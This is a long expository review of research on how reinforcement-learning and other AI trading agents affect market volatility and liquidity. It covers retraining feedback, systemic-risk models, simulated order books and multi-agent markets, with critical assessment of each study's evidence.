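A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the thing predicted. Perdomo and co-authors developed a theory of this for machine learning in 2020. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) notes that the idea had long been central to economics and finance, while machine learning had developed on the assumption that the world does not change. When a model changes its surroundings, its developers often notice only that the new data no longer resemble the training data, and they naturally respond by retraining it.

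The theory's main concept is a stable point, a model that retraining leaves unchanged because it fits the data that its own use produces. In the example, the stable point is f = a / (1 − c). Retraining reaches it from any starting estimate if c lies between −1 and 1, because the gap between the estimate and the stable point then shrinks each time. More generally, retraining converges if changes in the model affect the data weakly enough. No other f would give smaller forecast errors in the example, but the agent still makes no money at the stable point when c = 0.5 and loses money when c = 0.8.

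Convergence also requires plenty of data. If the developers retrain on 250 daily returns, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.06, and the error affects the agent's orders and, through them, the next data set. The estimates then fluctuate around the stable point without settling. Something similar may explain why, in Shimao's simulation, a number of the networks' coefficients settled when the networks retrained repeatedly on the same random shocks but kept drifting when the shocks were new each time.

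Retraining also spread the effect to investors who had changed nothing else. In one of Shimao's calculations, much of the private information lost from the price was lost because investors who kept their old model retrained it on prices that others had moved. These investors then traded less on what only they knew, so the price reflected less information, which is not the same as a rise in volatility.

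A widely used model can also pull the price towards its own valuation. *Performative Market Making* (2025) describes this with an equation in which the price drifts towards the model's valuation at a rate of ε times the gap between the two. With ε = 0, the expected change in the price is zero. Suppose the model values a share at $52, the price is $50, and ε is 0.1 per day. The price starts to rise by about 20 cents a day, and half the gap closes within a week. The model's valuation will look accurate whether or not the share is worth $52.

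### A model of AI adoption

Most traders do not use the same agent, so a market-wide version of the example has to allow for how many use AI and how alike their systems are. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, combine four quantities into one number, r:

r = adoption share × signal correlation × feedback strength / price impact

The adoption share is the fraction of investment institutions that trade on AI forecasts. Signal correlation says how far their systems make the same errors. Feedback strength is the fraction of any gap between price and true value that carries over into the value itself in the next period. For instance, a company whose share price has fallen may have to pay more to borrow. The losses in extreme events are then larger by a factor of

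multiplier = 1 / (1 − r)

This is the sum 1 + r + r² + …, where each term is another round of feedback. It has the same form as the retraining example, with r in place of c. Meng and Chen estimate an adoption share of 0.70, a correlation of 0.60 and a feedback strength of 0.28. They put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. The three estimates multiply to only about 0.12, so the range for r also depends on price impact being between roughly 0.34 and 0.78 in the model's units.

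Meng and Chen's treatment of price impact is a problem. They divide by it, so higher impact weakens feedback, whereas in Kyle's model and the retraining example higher impact strengthens feedback because each order moves the price further. In Meng and Chen's model, impact falls as adoption grows because market makers can partly predict the orders that AI traders have in common. They interpret this fall as a loss of market depth, but their list of parameters defines impact as the inverse of depth, so a fall would mean a deeper market. If impact belonged in the numerator, r would grow more slowly than adoption, and the acceleration they emphasize would disappear. The effect of falling impact is modest either way. If the AI systems' common error varies as much as the asset's value, Meng and Chen's formula lowers impact by about 8% at the estimated values.

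The feedback equation also contains no retraining. Meng and Chen present their model as new because its AI systems learn from prices they have distorted, but the equation describes how prices change true values through borrowing costs, collateral and sentiment. They base their estimate on how long share prices stay away from analysts' forecasts. They acknowledge that these gaps would also last if investors were simply learning at a sensible pace.

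Meng and Chen use the quarterly reports in which large investment managers list their US shareholdings. A measure of similarity between pairs of portfolios, which is 0 for no overlap and 1 for identical holdings, rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in 2017–2022. The change is small, and AI is only one possible reason for it. To isolate the effect of AI, they need something that influences adoption but has no separate connection to convergence. Their main choice is built partly from the convergence of all the other managers, which comes close to using the outcome to explain itself. An alternative based on Nvidia's data center revenue gives a consistent estimate, and they call the evidence suggestive.

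More tellingly, differences in returns between pairs of managers who did not use AI were 41% larger in stressed quarters than in calm ones. Among pairs of AI users they were only 8% larger, which could be due to chance. This is consistent with the AI users' systems making the same mistakes in calm and stressed periods, but the sample includes few crises, and quarterly data can't show what happens within a day. The paper's intraday figures for crashes come from its own model, so they can't be used to test that model.

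Meng and Chen also simulated 500 institutions and 1,000 noise traders over about 20 years of trading days, in a market where orders move the price. The largest fall from a peak was 13.8% when the adoption share was 0.1 and the correlation was 0.3, and 39.8% when the adoption share was 0.9 and the correlation was 0.7. When institutions chose for themselves whether to adopt, adoption rose from 0.1 to only about 0.4, whereas the theory warns of near-universal adoption. Price impact depends on recent volatility and not on adoption here, so the simulation doesn't test the disputed part of the formula.

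They also claim that the shift to AI is hard to reverse, but only if people lose their skills. By their theorem, adoption without skill loss falls as easily as it rose. With skill loss, human forecast errors grow each period by an amount that depends on how much managers rely on AI, so returning to human judgment becomes less and less attractive. In the simulation, the shift to AI took about 8 years and reversing it took more than 15.

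The rate of skill loss comes from research on how people forget skills, and it looks too fast. If it applies to each trading day, a manager who gives AI half the weight in decisions would have twelve times the error variance after a year. The basic equation also has no term for recovery, though a more detailed version in the same paper lets skill return slowly once managers work independently again. Firms can also hire people, and a manager who has stopped doing a task may still be able to do it. Meng and Chen accept that they cannot yet distinguish lost skill from sensible delegation. Skill loss is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about what would make AI adoption hard to reverse, but there is little direct evidence for it from finance.

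### A Q-learner among rational investors

Unlike the retraining example, *Trading against Algorithms* (Banerjee and Szydlowski, 2025) includes investors who understand what the learner is doing and trade against it for profit. The risky asset pays dividends that change at random, and its price adjusts until the investors and one large Q-learning trader together hold the whole supply.

The Q-learner estimates the value of buying one share and of selling one share. After each return it updates both, because it can work out what the opposite trade would have earned. The expected future reward is the same for both actions and cancels out, so a single number Q, the estimated advantage of buying over selling, is enough to describe the learner:

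new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + 2α × return

With a learning rate α of 0.1, a return of $1 moves Q from 0 to 0.20. The learner's position follows an S-shaped curve in Q, from selling one share when Q is very negative to buying one share when Q is very positive. In the middle of the curve, an extra dollar of return makes it buy about a tenth of a share more. At Q = 4, where it already holds nearly a full share, an extra dollar adds less than a hundredth of a share.

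Volatility again has the familiar form:

volatility = volatility without the learner / (1 − m)

Here m is 2α times the amount by which the price rises when Q rises by one. A good dividend raises the price, the return raises Q, the learner buys, and the price rises further. If m is 0.25, volatility is a third higher than without the learner. Volatility is highest when Q is near zero, because every return can then change the learner's position. A higher learning rate or a larger learner also raises it.

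The rational investors reduce the damage but don't eliminate it. They sell when the learner pushes the price too high, but they dislike risk and want to be paid for taking the other side. Their presence keeps m below 1, so volatility stays finite. It also makes returns tend to reverse, whereas in the retraining example they continued. The model assumes these investors know a lot, however. Banerjee and Szydlowski prove that they can infer the learning rate and other settings from prices, but only if they already know that the other trader is this particular kind of Q-learner, and real trading firms keep such information private.

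Banerjee and Szydlowski cite as evidence for the prediction a study of 42 stock exchanges by Boehmer, Fong and Wu, who found that more algorithmic trading raised short-term volatility. But that study covers all kinds of algorithms, many of them scripted.

More volatility did not always leave investors worse off. In the basic version, the learner loses money on average and the rational investors gain. In an extended version, investors also trade to hedge other risks, and in the main numerical example three quarters of them want to sell. Their selling lowers the price, and the learner finds that buying from them is profitable. It can earn a profit while the sellers get a better price. The investors who would otherwise have bought those shares cheaply lose, but the average investor gains despite the higher volatility.

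This result depends on a learner taking the other side when others want to trade. In the model, everyone can trade at a single price and there is no order book that could run empty, so it cannot capture what happens when a learner withdraws.

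## Learning agents added to a rule-based order book

A simulated order book can run out of orders, so researchers can use it to measure how a learning agent affects liquidity as well as prices. The cleanest test is to measure a market of scripted agents, add a learning agent, and measure the market again. Dicks and Gebbie (2022) did this in *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model*. An agent-based model simulates a market in which prices come from the orders of many individual programs. The learning agent in the paper has to sell a large block of shares within a day, the same kind of task the mutual fund company gave its program on 6 May 2010. Dicks, Paskaramoorthy and Gebbie (2022) later revised the paper under the same title and added a claim about volatility.

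### The scripted market

The market has 44 scripted agents, 30 of which imitate fast market makers. These 30 place only limit orders, respond to every change in the order book, favor the side with fewer waiting orders, and cancel any order that hasn't traded within about 20 minutes of market time.

The other 14 place only market orders. Six are fundamentalists. Each starts the day with a fixed estimate of the share's value, buys when the ask is below it and sells when the bid is above it. About two thirds of these estimates lie within 4% of the opening price. The remaining eight are chartists, which follow trends. Each keeps its own moving average of past prices, buys when the bid is above that average and sells when the ask is below it. Chartists therefore push the price further in the direction it has already moved, while fundamentalists push it back towards their estimates.

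The agents don't take turns. Each one acts when the book changes, and 25 seconds of computing stand for an eight-hour trading day.

Dicks and Gebbie adjusted six settings, including the numbers of chartists and fundamentalists, until eight statistics of the simulated prices came reasonably close to those from a real day of trading. The real prices were for Naspers, a South African technology group, on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange on 8 July 2019. The table compares some features of the two markets.

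| Measure | Real market | Simulated market |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of returns, per order-book event | 0.014% | 0.023% |
| Tail index (lower means more extreme moves) | 1.99 | 1.23 |
| Hurst exponent (explained below) | 0.468 | 0.395 |
| Limit orders in a day | 15,104 | 12,071 |
| Trades in a day | 2,510 | 5,467 |
| Shares traded in a day | 498,981 | 745,362 |

They called the result a partial success. Even before any learning agent is added, the simulated market is rougher than the real one and varies a lot from run to run. Over 100 runs with fresh random numbers, the standard deviation of returns averaged 0.045%, with an interval from 0 to 0.108%.

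Much of this comes from how the scripts choose order sizes. Most orders are small, but a few are very large, up to 10 million shares, or 13 times a normal day's trading. At some moments nobody can buy or sell enough to move the price, and at others a few hundred shares clear one side of the book.

### The learned seller

The agent uses Q-learning and has 21,500, 43,000 or 86,000 shares to sell, about 3%, 6% or 12% of a day's trading. It starts from a time-weighted schedule (TWAP), which divides the block into 430 equal slices of 50, 100 or 200 shares. At each of up to 430 decisions, the agent multiplies the slice by a number between 0 and 2, in steps of 0.25, and sells that many shares with a market order.

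The agent's state consists of the time left, the shares left, the spread and the quantity waiting at the best bid. Dicks and Gebbie divided each of these into either 5 or 10 levels, which, with nine possible actions, gives a table of 5,625 or 90,000 cells. The reward is the cash from each sale, so shares still unsold at the end of the day earn nothing. Each agent trained for 1,000 simulated days, with a learning rate of 0.1 and an exploration rate that fell from 100% to 1% over the first 750 days.

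All six agents (three block sizes, each with a small and a large table) learned to raise their revenue, mostly during the first 250 days. They also learned to sell more shares early in the day and to finish in fewer trades. This makes sense in a thin market, where an agent that waits may not find enough buyers.

The agents were much worse at responding to the state of the book. Only one of the three agents with small tables learned to sell more when the spread was narrow and many buyers were waiting. The agents with large tables sold most when the spread was wide and few buyers were waiting. Dicks and Gebbie attribute this to a lack of practice, because the spread was at its narrowest about 60% of the time and the agents had few chances to correct their estimates for other conditions. At 430 decisions a day, each cell in the large table gets fewer than five updates on average over 1,000 days,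 compared with about 76 in the small table.

An undertrained agent can therefore be worse for liquidity than a simple equal-slice schedule, which ignores the state of the book. These agents had learned to sell most aggressively when there were fewest buyers.

### What changed in the market

Most of the eight statistics barely changed when the learner joined. The exception was the Hurst exponent, H, which describes how the typical price change grows with time. Over n steps, it is about n^H times the typical change over one step. If each step is independent of the last, H is 0.5, and the price typically moves about 10 times as far in 100 steps as in one. A lower H means that moves tend to reverse. In the simulated market, H was 0.395, so the price typically moved only about 6 times as far in 100 steps as in one.

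With the learner selling, H consistently fell below 0.329, the bottom of the model's confidence interval, for all but the smallest block. At that value, the price moves less than 5 times as far in 100 steps as in one. The learner's sales probably pushed the price down briefly before the market makers refilled the book and the fundamentalists bought. If single steps are no larger than before, the lower H means smaller price swings over longer periods. It also takes the simulation further from the real market, where H was 0.468.

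The learner also affected how long trades kept going in the same direction. In real markets, buying tends to follow buying and selling to follow selling, mainly because large investors split their orders into many pieces. The scripted agents don't split orders, but their trades persist in one direction because the chartists herd, and this persistence fades more slowly than in the real data. Three of the six learners reduced this persistence, even though they only sell and split their orders, probably because their sales interrupted the chartists' long runs of buying.

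In both the real and the simulated market, price impact follows a power law, so doubling the size of a trade multiplies the price change by a constant factor. Adding the learner did not change that factor. But when the learner had a larger block to sell, both sales and other agents' purchases of a given size moved the price more, which means the market had less depth in Kyle's sense.

Larger blocks also made liquidity shocks, in which the buy side of the book emptied and the price dropped sharply, more frequent and more severe. An order to sell 50 shares had a little over a 20% chance of using up everything at the best bid, and an order to sell 200 shares had a little under a 40% chance. Most waiting orders in this model sit at the best price, so a sale that uses up the best bid often clears the whole side. A few falls were so large that Dicks and Gebbie trimmed them from their chart of the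 learners' revenue to keep it readable.

These shocks differ from the Flash Crash because the scripted market makers never leave. They keep responding to every change in the book, and Dicks and Gebbie designed them this way partly to prevent liquidity crashes. The experiment can therefore show a seller overwhelming a thin book, but it can't show market makers withdrawing. Such withdrawals depend on how market makers behave, including those that learn their quotes.

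It is also hard to tell how much of this comes from learning. Both versions of the paper compare a market with the seller to one without it, and a script selling the same 86,000 shares in equal slices would also have used up bids. The closest thing to a test of learning is that Dicks and Gebbie recorded the market's statistics every 100 training days, starting when the agent still chose at random. Most of the statistics stayed level as the agent improved, and only the Hurst exponent drifted down slightly, for the larger blocks. By these measures, the extra selling mattered more than what the agent had learned.

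### Did volatility rise?

In the abstract of the later version, Dicks and colleagues write that the learner can raise micro-price volatility when trading volumes increase. The first version's abstract doesn't mention volatility.

The micro-price is an average of the best bid and the best ask, weighted by the quantity waiting at each. If 2 lots wait at a bid of $1.50 and 3 lots at an ask of $1.53, the micro-price is (2 × 1.50 + 3 × 1.53) / 5, or $1.518. If 2 more lots join the bid, it falls to about $1.513, although nobody has traded and both quotes are unchanged. A seller that keeps selling into the bid makes the micro-price fluctuate even while the mid price stays the same.

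The evidence for the claim is that larger blocks came with more extreme price moves, as expected from the liquidity shocks, and that some learners increased the autocorrelation of absolute returns. This autocorrelation measures how strongly large moves tend to follow large moves and small moves to follow small ones, which is different from the level of volatility. Price moves of 1%, 1%, 3% and 3% are as large on average as moves of 1%, 3%, 1% and 3%, but only the first series has a calm spell and a rough one. In the first version of the paper, Dicks and Gebbie had seen no significant difference in this pattern from the market without the learner, although they noted under the chart that some agents could strengthen it.

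The ordinary standard deviation of returns was among the statistics that hardly changed. But the interval around its value runs from 0.016% to 0.030%, so the learner could have raised volatility by up to 30% and stayed within it. Dicks and colleagues reused the same five sets of random numbers throughout training. This helps isolate the learner's effect, since the scripted market would repeat itself without the learner, but it shows the effect on only five versions of the trading day.

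Based on these two papers, a large seller made extreme moves more common in this market, and any effect on everyday volatility was too small for the experiment to detect.

### Many learners at once

A single seller can only push the price down, but in *Many learning agents interacting with an agent-based market model* (2023, revised August 2024), Dicks, Paskaramoorthy and Gebbie put several learning agents into the market together, some buying and some selling. Some could use only market orders, while others could also place limit orders and so supply liquidity. The reward balanced the price an agent got against a penalty for failing to finish trading in time.

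The experiments varied the number of learners, the size of the blocks and the size of the state space to see how each changed the market's behavior. The effect need not grow with the number of learners. Under Kyle's rule, ten buyers and ten sellers with equal blocks could leave the price unchanged, whereas twenty sellers would push it down a long way.

Dicks, Paskaramoorthy and Gebbie found that the learners made the simulated market better match the stylized facts of real prices, which are statistical regularities such as the clustering of volatile periods. They concluded that models of order-level trading need agents of this kind. But the gain in realism may owe more to order splitting than to learning. Traders who split large orders are common in real markets, but the scripted market had lacked them. Scripted traders can split orders too, and in the earlier paper Dicks and Gebbie suggested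 having the fundamentalists do so on a time-weighted schedule.

Even with the learners, the market's dynamics were less complex than those of real data. Comparing complexity is a more demanding test than matching stylized facts, because quite different models can reproduce the same facts. In a 2005 study that Dicks and colleagues cite, Farmer and co-authors modeled traders with almost no intelligence and explained 96% of the variance in spreads and 76% of the variance in the price diffusion rate, a measure of volatility. If random orders and the rules of the exchange can account for that much, a realistic level of volatility is weak evidence that the traders behave realistically. The learners in the many-agent market also traded against programs with fixed rules, unlike those in markets made only of learners.

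### Recorded data and markets that react

In the first study, Dicks and Gebbie compared the learned seller's revenue with the opening mid price times the number of shares, which they treated as the revenue from selling everything immediately. No agent consistently beat this figure, and at best they narrowed the gap.

Nobody could actually make the sale that the benchmark assumes. A single order for 21,500 shares would usually have gone far beyond the best bid, and even a tiny one would have paid half the spread. The agent's shortfall is more likely due to the lack of price information in its state than to the simple reward, which Dicks and colleagues blame. That reward was cash, which is what the benchmark measures. Without price information, the agent cannot wait for a good price, so it can only reduce the cost of the spread and of its own impact, both of which the benchmark assumes are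 zero.

Dicks and Gebbie suggested another reason, that the other traders reacted to the sales and the price did not fully recover. They modeled their agent on one that Hendricks and Wilcox trained on recorded market data in 2014. That agent cut execution costs by 10.3% compared with a standard schedule that balances price impact against the risk of waiting. The two studies used different benchmarks, so their results can't be compared directly. In the recorded data, the earlier agent's sales also did not affect later prices. To test their explanation, Dicks and Gebbie proposed training their agent on a recording of one simulated day and checking whether it beat the benchmark.

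Market replay means training an agent on recorded market data. According to Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues (2019), in *Get Real*, people who use it usually assume that their orders are too small and too far apart to affect the market. Because the recording fixes prices in advance, a replay experiment can measure an agent's trading costs but can't show whether the agent makes the market more or less volatile.

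The alternative is an interactive simulation like the one Dicks and Gebbie built. Balch and co-authors compared the two approaches in *How to evaluate trading strategies* (2019). *ABIDES* (2019) introduced free software of the same name for building interactive markets, designed with learning agents in mind. The software includes an exchange modeled on NASDAQ, the US stock exchange, and keeps time in nanoseconds. Agents must send the exchange messages to see the book or place an order, and the messages take time to arrive, as they do in real trading.

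ABIDES also records which agent placed each order. Kirilenko and colleagues needed confidential account records to learn this about the Flash Crash. In a simulation, a researcher can see which agents sold into a falling price, remove one of them and run the day again. The researcher can then tell whether that agent caused a rise in volatility, at least in the simulated market.

The weakness of these simulations is that researchers have to invent the other traders. Vyetrenko and colleagues used ABIDES to compare a market of agents that ignore the order book with one that also contained simple market makers, trend followers and agents that learn from past orders which prices are likely to trade. They found that the more varied market behaved more like a real one, but significant differences remained, and they suggested that adaptive learning agents might be needed to close the gap. In the many-agent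 study by Dicks, Paskaramoorthy and Gebbie, learning agents narrowed the gap but did not close it. A volatility figure from such a simulation is therefore better evidence of the direction of an effect than of its size, and even the direction could change with a different mix of traders.

A learned agent may also end up trading as a script would. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation*, Karpe and Fang (2020) trained an execution agent in ABIDES with a neural network in place of the Q-learning table. In some scenarios the agent settled on the time-weighted schedule. Such an agent places the same orders as the script, so it has the same effect on volatility.

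### Mixing recorded orders with learners

Interactive simulations are slow, which limits how much an agent can learn. Dicks and Gebbie stopped at 1,000 training days because of computing limits, and their agents with large tables were still discovering new states at the end. *JaxMARL-HFT* (Mohl, Li and colleagues, 2025) runs thousands of simulated markets in parallel on a graphics processor, which cuts training time by a factor of up to 240, so ten days of training could take an hour.

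Mohl and colleagues demonstrated two learning agents in November 2025, using a year of recorded data containing 400 million orders. One agent executes a large order and the other makes a market. Each has its own neural network and learns about the other only through what happens in the market. Both learned to beat standard benchmarks, though the researchers note that this took carefully designed actions and rewards.

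At each step, the system collects the learners' orders, shuffles them so that neither learner always goes first, and adds the next batch of historical orders. An exchange program then matches all the orders in one book. The learners' orders change the book, and the learners can react to one another. The historical orders also pass through the altered book, but the traders who placed them cannot react to the changes.

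Suppose a recorded trader offered to buy at $1.49 when the best bid was $1.50. If the learners' selling has since pushed the bid down to $1.46, the recorded offer still arrives at $1.49 and lifts the price back towards its historical path. A live trader who saw the price falling might have offered $1.45 or stayed out. The simulation therefore captures the mechanical part of price impact but leaves out much of how other people respond to a sale, so it would tend to understate a crash that spreads through frightened traders.

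Feedback between the learners can still appear. If volatility rose more with both active than with either one alone, their interaction would be a plausible cause. Mohl and colleagues measured training speed and trading performance and did not set out to test this. Their design does let researchers replace the recorded orders with another model of the market or add scripted agents, which would let the rest of the market react as well.

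## A simulated market in which every trader learns

The learners in these order books traded mostly against scripted traders and recorded orders. If every trader learns, the market is non-stationary for each of them, so the usual guarantee that Q-learning converges no longer applies.

### Learning against another learner

Suppose trader A has to sell 10,000 shares, in either the morning or the afternoon. Trader B tries to pick the same session, sell 10,000 shares just before A does and buy them back just after. The price starts at $50, λ is $0.0001 per share, and each order fills halfway between the price before it and the price after it. If B picks the other session, A sells at $49.50 on average and receives $5,000 less than it would have at $50. If B picks the same session, A sells at $48.50 on average and receives $15,000 less, while B makes $10,000.

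To A, B's orders are simply part of how the market behaves. The probability that A sees state s′ after taking action a in state s is an average over what B might do:

PA(s′ | s, a) = sum over b of πB(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b)

Here πB(b | s) is the probability that B's strategy gives to action b in state s. The last term describes how the exchange turns both traders' orders into prices, and it never changes. But πB changes whenever B updates its strategy, so PA changes too. If B picks the morning with probability 0.9, a morning sale by A leaves the price at $48 nine times in ten and costs $14,000 on average, while an afternoon sale costs $6,000, so A learns to sell in the afternoon. B then no longer profits from trading in the morning and moves to the afternoon as well. This reverses the two costs, so A goes back to the morning and B follows. The retrained forecaster's data changed because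 of its own trades, whereas A's results can change even if A does the same thing every day.

The proof that Q-learning works treats each cell of the table as a running average of noisy observations of one fixed number, and it requires the learning rate to shrink over time so that the noise averages out. In the example, that number keeps changing. With a shrinking learning rate, A averages over everything B has ever done and estimates the cost of each session at about $10,000, whichever one B is using now. With a constant rate, A follows B's changes a little late, and B can profit from the delay. The only stable outcome is for both to choose a session by coin toss, which a Q-learning agent can do only while exploring.

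*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) ranks the methods for coping with this problem. The simplest ignore the other learners, the next forget old experience, and the most elaborate model how the others reason. Even without the proof, learning may still work and prices may still be stable. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents that ignore one another's learning may never settle in theory but can still perform well enough in practice. If B stops learning, πB is constant again and the guarantee for A is restored. Researchers can therefore learn something by comparing a market whose traders have stopped learning with one whose traders keep learning.

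### Market makers and takers that learn together

*Stock market microstructure inference via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Lussange, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2019) describes an early simulated stock market in which every trader learns, calibrated to London Stock Exchange data from 2007 to 2018. Its agents are all investors of the same general kind. *Reinforcement Learning in Agent-Based Market Simulation* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses only 14 agents but gives them different jobs. Four are market makers, which place one buy and one sell order at every step and choose the size and prices. Ten are takers, which can send a market order of fixed size or do nothing. Each agent has its own neural network, and all of them trade in one limit order book without taking turns.

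Half of each agent's reward is profit, with a penalty for gains and losses on its holdings. The other half depends on how close the agent comes to a target. For market makers, the target is a share of all the liquidity that market makers supply. Three aim for half and the fourth aims for all, so they compete to supply more. Takers have targets for how often to buy and sell, which add up to 4.8 buy orders and 5 sell orders per step across the ten takers. Both kinds of target favor a calm market, because makers lose reward if they leave and the takers' buy and sell targets nearly balance.

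Yao and colleagues let the agents learn for 36,000 steps, or ten hours, and then ran the market for another ten hours in two versions, one in which the agents kept learning and one in which they stopped learning. A third version used the same networks before any training. They repeated the experiment with ten sets of random numbers and compared the results with a market of 100 zero-intelligence agents, which trade at random, and with Google, Apple and Amazon shares on one day in June 2012.

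The main comparison uses excess kurtosis, which measures how much of the variation in returns comes from rare, extreme ones. It is zero for the bell-shaped normal distribution. If 98 out of 100 returns are 1% up or down and the other two are 10% up or down, it is about 20. Doubling every return leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't measure volatility.

| Market | 1-second returns | 30-second | 1-minute | 2-minute |
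|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real shares | 92.3 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Random traders | 3.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Learners, still learning | 10.2 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| Learners, frozen | 142.7 | 117.9 | 98.1 | 54.0 |
| Learners, untrained | 74.3 | 38.1 | 26.7 | 16.9 |

Over 30 seconds or more, the agents that kept learning came closest to the real shares. Over one second they were far off, and the untrained networks came closest. Freezing the agents made the market stationary for each of them, yet extreme returns became far more important. A plausible reason is that each agent had learned while the others were still changing, so its response may have suited their final strategies badly, and no agent could correct this once they all froze. Yao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a few extreme runs out of ten could dominate such averages.

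The market of agents that kept learning also showed more volatility clustering than the market of random traders, with a higher autocorrelation of absolute returns. In the random market, the autocorrelation of squared returns was well below that of the real data. This makes sense because a learner sees the last five mid prices and can react to a large move, while a random trader ignores it. Results varied much less from run to run with random traders.

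Volatility depended heavily on the rewards. In further simulations, Yao and colleagues rewarded takers for profit alone but left the makers' reward unchanged. The standard deviation of the price (not of returns) was 21.2, and it varied almost as much between runs. When they rewarded both takers and makers for profit alone, it was 0.19, less than a hundredth as large. The price may have varied so much in the first case because takers without targets had no reason to balance their buying and selling, while makers chasing market share had a reason to keep quoting as the price ran away.

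### A sudden large sale

Yao and colleagues then added a scripted seller that sold 30,000 shares a second for five seconds, waited 400 seconds and started again, 88 times in all. The price fell and stayed down with untrained agents, recovered fully with frozen agents, and recovered only partly with agents that kept learning.

They consider the partial recovery the most realistic, since a large sale in a real market usually has a temporary effect and a smaller permanent one. But the simulated share had no underlying value, so the seller had no information that could justify a permanent effect. By that standard, the frozen agents' full recovery is the better response. The case for a lower price is that the seller added 13.2 million shares over the run, and the others had limited money to hold them.

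Yao and colleagues tested what the market makers had learned by feeding their networks order books with unequal buying and selling sides, as after a sudden sale. The makers that had kept learning placed their orders further from the mid price than the other groups, and moved both their buy and sell quotes down. All the groups quoted alike when the order books were balanced.

In another experiment, the takers' targets changed every 10,000 steps, so that they mostly sold for a while and then mostly bought. The makers learned to widen their spreads whether the price was rising or falling, and to shift both quotes in the direction it was moving. Quoting this way protects a market maker from trading at stale prices, but it also means that a run of one-sided orders moves the price further, and that sellers get worse terms when there are few buyers. The makers did this even though they were rewarded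 for staying in the market.

### Patient and impatient traders

*Financial Market as a Self-Organized Ecosystem* (Hashimoto, Takata and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of 200 traders, one of whom acts at each step, with no designated market maker. All the traders use the same neural network, but its input includes the trader's own risk aversion, discount factor and accuracy of information about the share's underlying value. The discount factors range from 0.90 to 0.999. A trader gets about ten turns in a simulated day, so a reward about a day ahead counts for roughly a third as much as an immediate one at 0.90, and almost as much at 0.999.

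After training, the impatient traders tended to buy above the mid price and sell below it, which gets a trade done quickly and uses up liquidity. The patient traders tended to ask for better prices, and their orders waited longer in the book. The rules did not tie patience to either role. When Hashimoto and colleagues gave every trader the same discount factor and trained them again, the traders' combined utility, which adjusts their wealth for risk, fell by 15%. Differences in information had little effect on combined utility.

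This is good evidence that learners can divide the work of supplying and using liquidity among themselves. It is weaker evidence that they would keep a market liquid on their own, because the reward includes two penalties unrelated to the trader's own money. Every trader loses reward when the order book is thin or lopsided, and when the price stays on one side of the underlying value for a long time. Hashimoto and colleagues interpret the way prices followed value as a norm the traders learned collectively, but the second penalty is a simpler explanation. Training the same traders without either penalty would show how much of the liquidity came from patience.

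The network also learned to sell more as volatility rose, especially for the more risk-averse traders. The penalties may have limited the effect here, but in a market without them, selling in response to volatility could easily cause more of it.

### Learners that spoil each other's training

*(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) gives more evidence on whether learning itself causes trouble, because it compares AI traders with perfectly informed traders in the same market. The study simulates ten US stocks whose prices move partway back to normal after unusual highs and lows, so public information predicts some of the return. One, two or five AI traders split their money between a stock and a riskless asset, and their reward is the return on the whole portfolio. Their orders move the price, and buying another 1% of a company's shares raises it by about 2.7%. The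 perfectly informed traders know all of this in advance, including how their own orders affect the price.

A single AI trader with money equal to 1% of the stock's market value earned about 3.7% per period, while the benchmark earned 4.6%. Five AI traders with 10% of that value between them lost about 1.8% per period and would have done better holding only the riskless asset. Five benchmark traders earned 1.2%.

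Part of this happens because successful trading weakens any pattern it exploits. Without AI traders, public information explained 13.3% of the variance in returns. The five AI traders cut that to 7.6%, and the benchmark traders would have cut it to 4.5%. But the AI traders also invested too much, because they underestimated how far their combined buying moved the price.

During training, every AI trader chose its investment at random to explore. The πB in the formula above was therefore random while each one learned, but afterward each traded against others that were using what they had learned. To measure how much this lowered returns, Gufler and colleagues instead trained one AI trader alongside benchmark traders, then placed it in the same market as before. Its returns were up to 2.8% higher.

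This effect, which they call a learning externality, contributes to the losses but is not the main cause. In the case with five traders and 10% of market value, the gap to the benchmark was 3.0 percentage points. The others' exploration accounted for 1.0 point. Another 2.9 points arose because the best response is hard to learn even when opponents' strategies are fixed. The AI traders won back 0.9 points because their opponents were weaker than benchmark traders. With only 1% of market value, the loss from the others' exploration was close to zero.

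The AI traders lowered volatility in every case, by between 0.5% and 3.1% compared with a market that had none. Benchmark traders lowered it by up to 4.6%. Gufler and colleagues also tested liquidity by raising the supply of a stock by 1% for a single period. With no traders the price falls by 1%, and with five well-funded benchmark traders it falls by only 0.85%. With the five AI traders it fell by slightly more than 1%, a difference small enough that the safest conclusion is that they didn't help. They had learned that a low price usually means that other investors like the stock less, which reverses slowly. They therefore bought too little when the cause was a brief surge in supply, a weakness that the volatility results don't show.

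### Agents that cannot move the price

Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, asked which kinds of trained trading agent cause market stress. They defined three kinds by their rewards. A rational agent's reward is its risk-adjusted return, minus penalties for volatility and frequent trading. A manipulator gets a bonus for trading often, and a herd-follower gets one for holding more after the price has risen. The agents trained on about two years of hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies, choosing each hour whether to be fully invested, half invested or not invested at all.

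Herd-followers had the most frequent but shortest periods of stress, while manipulators had the fewest but longest. The rational agents had the steadiest risk-adjusted returns, even though their returns were the most volatile. Based on these results, Aldridge and colleagues suggested rules aimed at particular behaviors, such as fees that rise with the number of cancelled orders.

But none of the agents, including the manipulator, can move the price, because each trained alone on historical data. An hour counts as "stress" if the agent's own strategy lost more than 2%. Prices that don't respond to trades are an odd fit with the setting, which assumes that trades go through an automated market maker, a formula that sets the price from the quantities of two assets in a pool. With the most common formula, a purchase that adds 1% to the cash in the pool raises the price by about 2%. Aldridge and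 colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot show how one type of agent's trades affect prices or the other types, and describe the results as motivation for later tests.

The study can show how a reward shapes a strategy. The herd-follower's decisions depended mostly on recent price changes, the manipulator's on short-term volatility and its current position, and the rational agent's on how far the price had fallen from its recent high. Even this evidence is thin, because each configuration was trained only once, and two of the rational agents learned never to invest.

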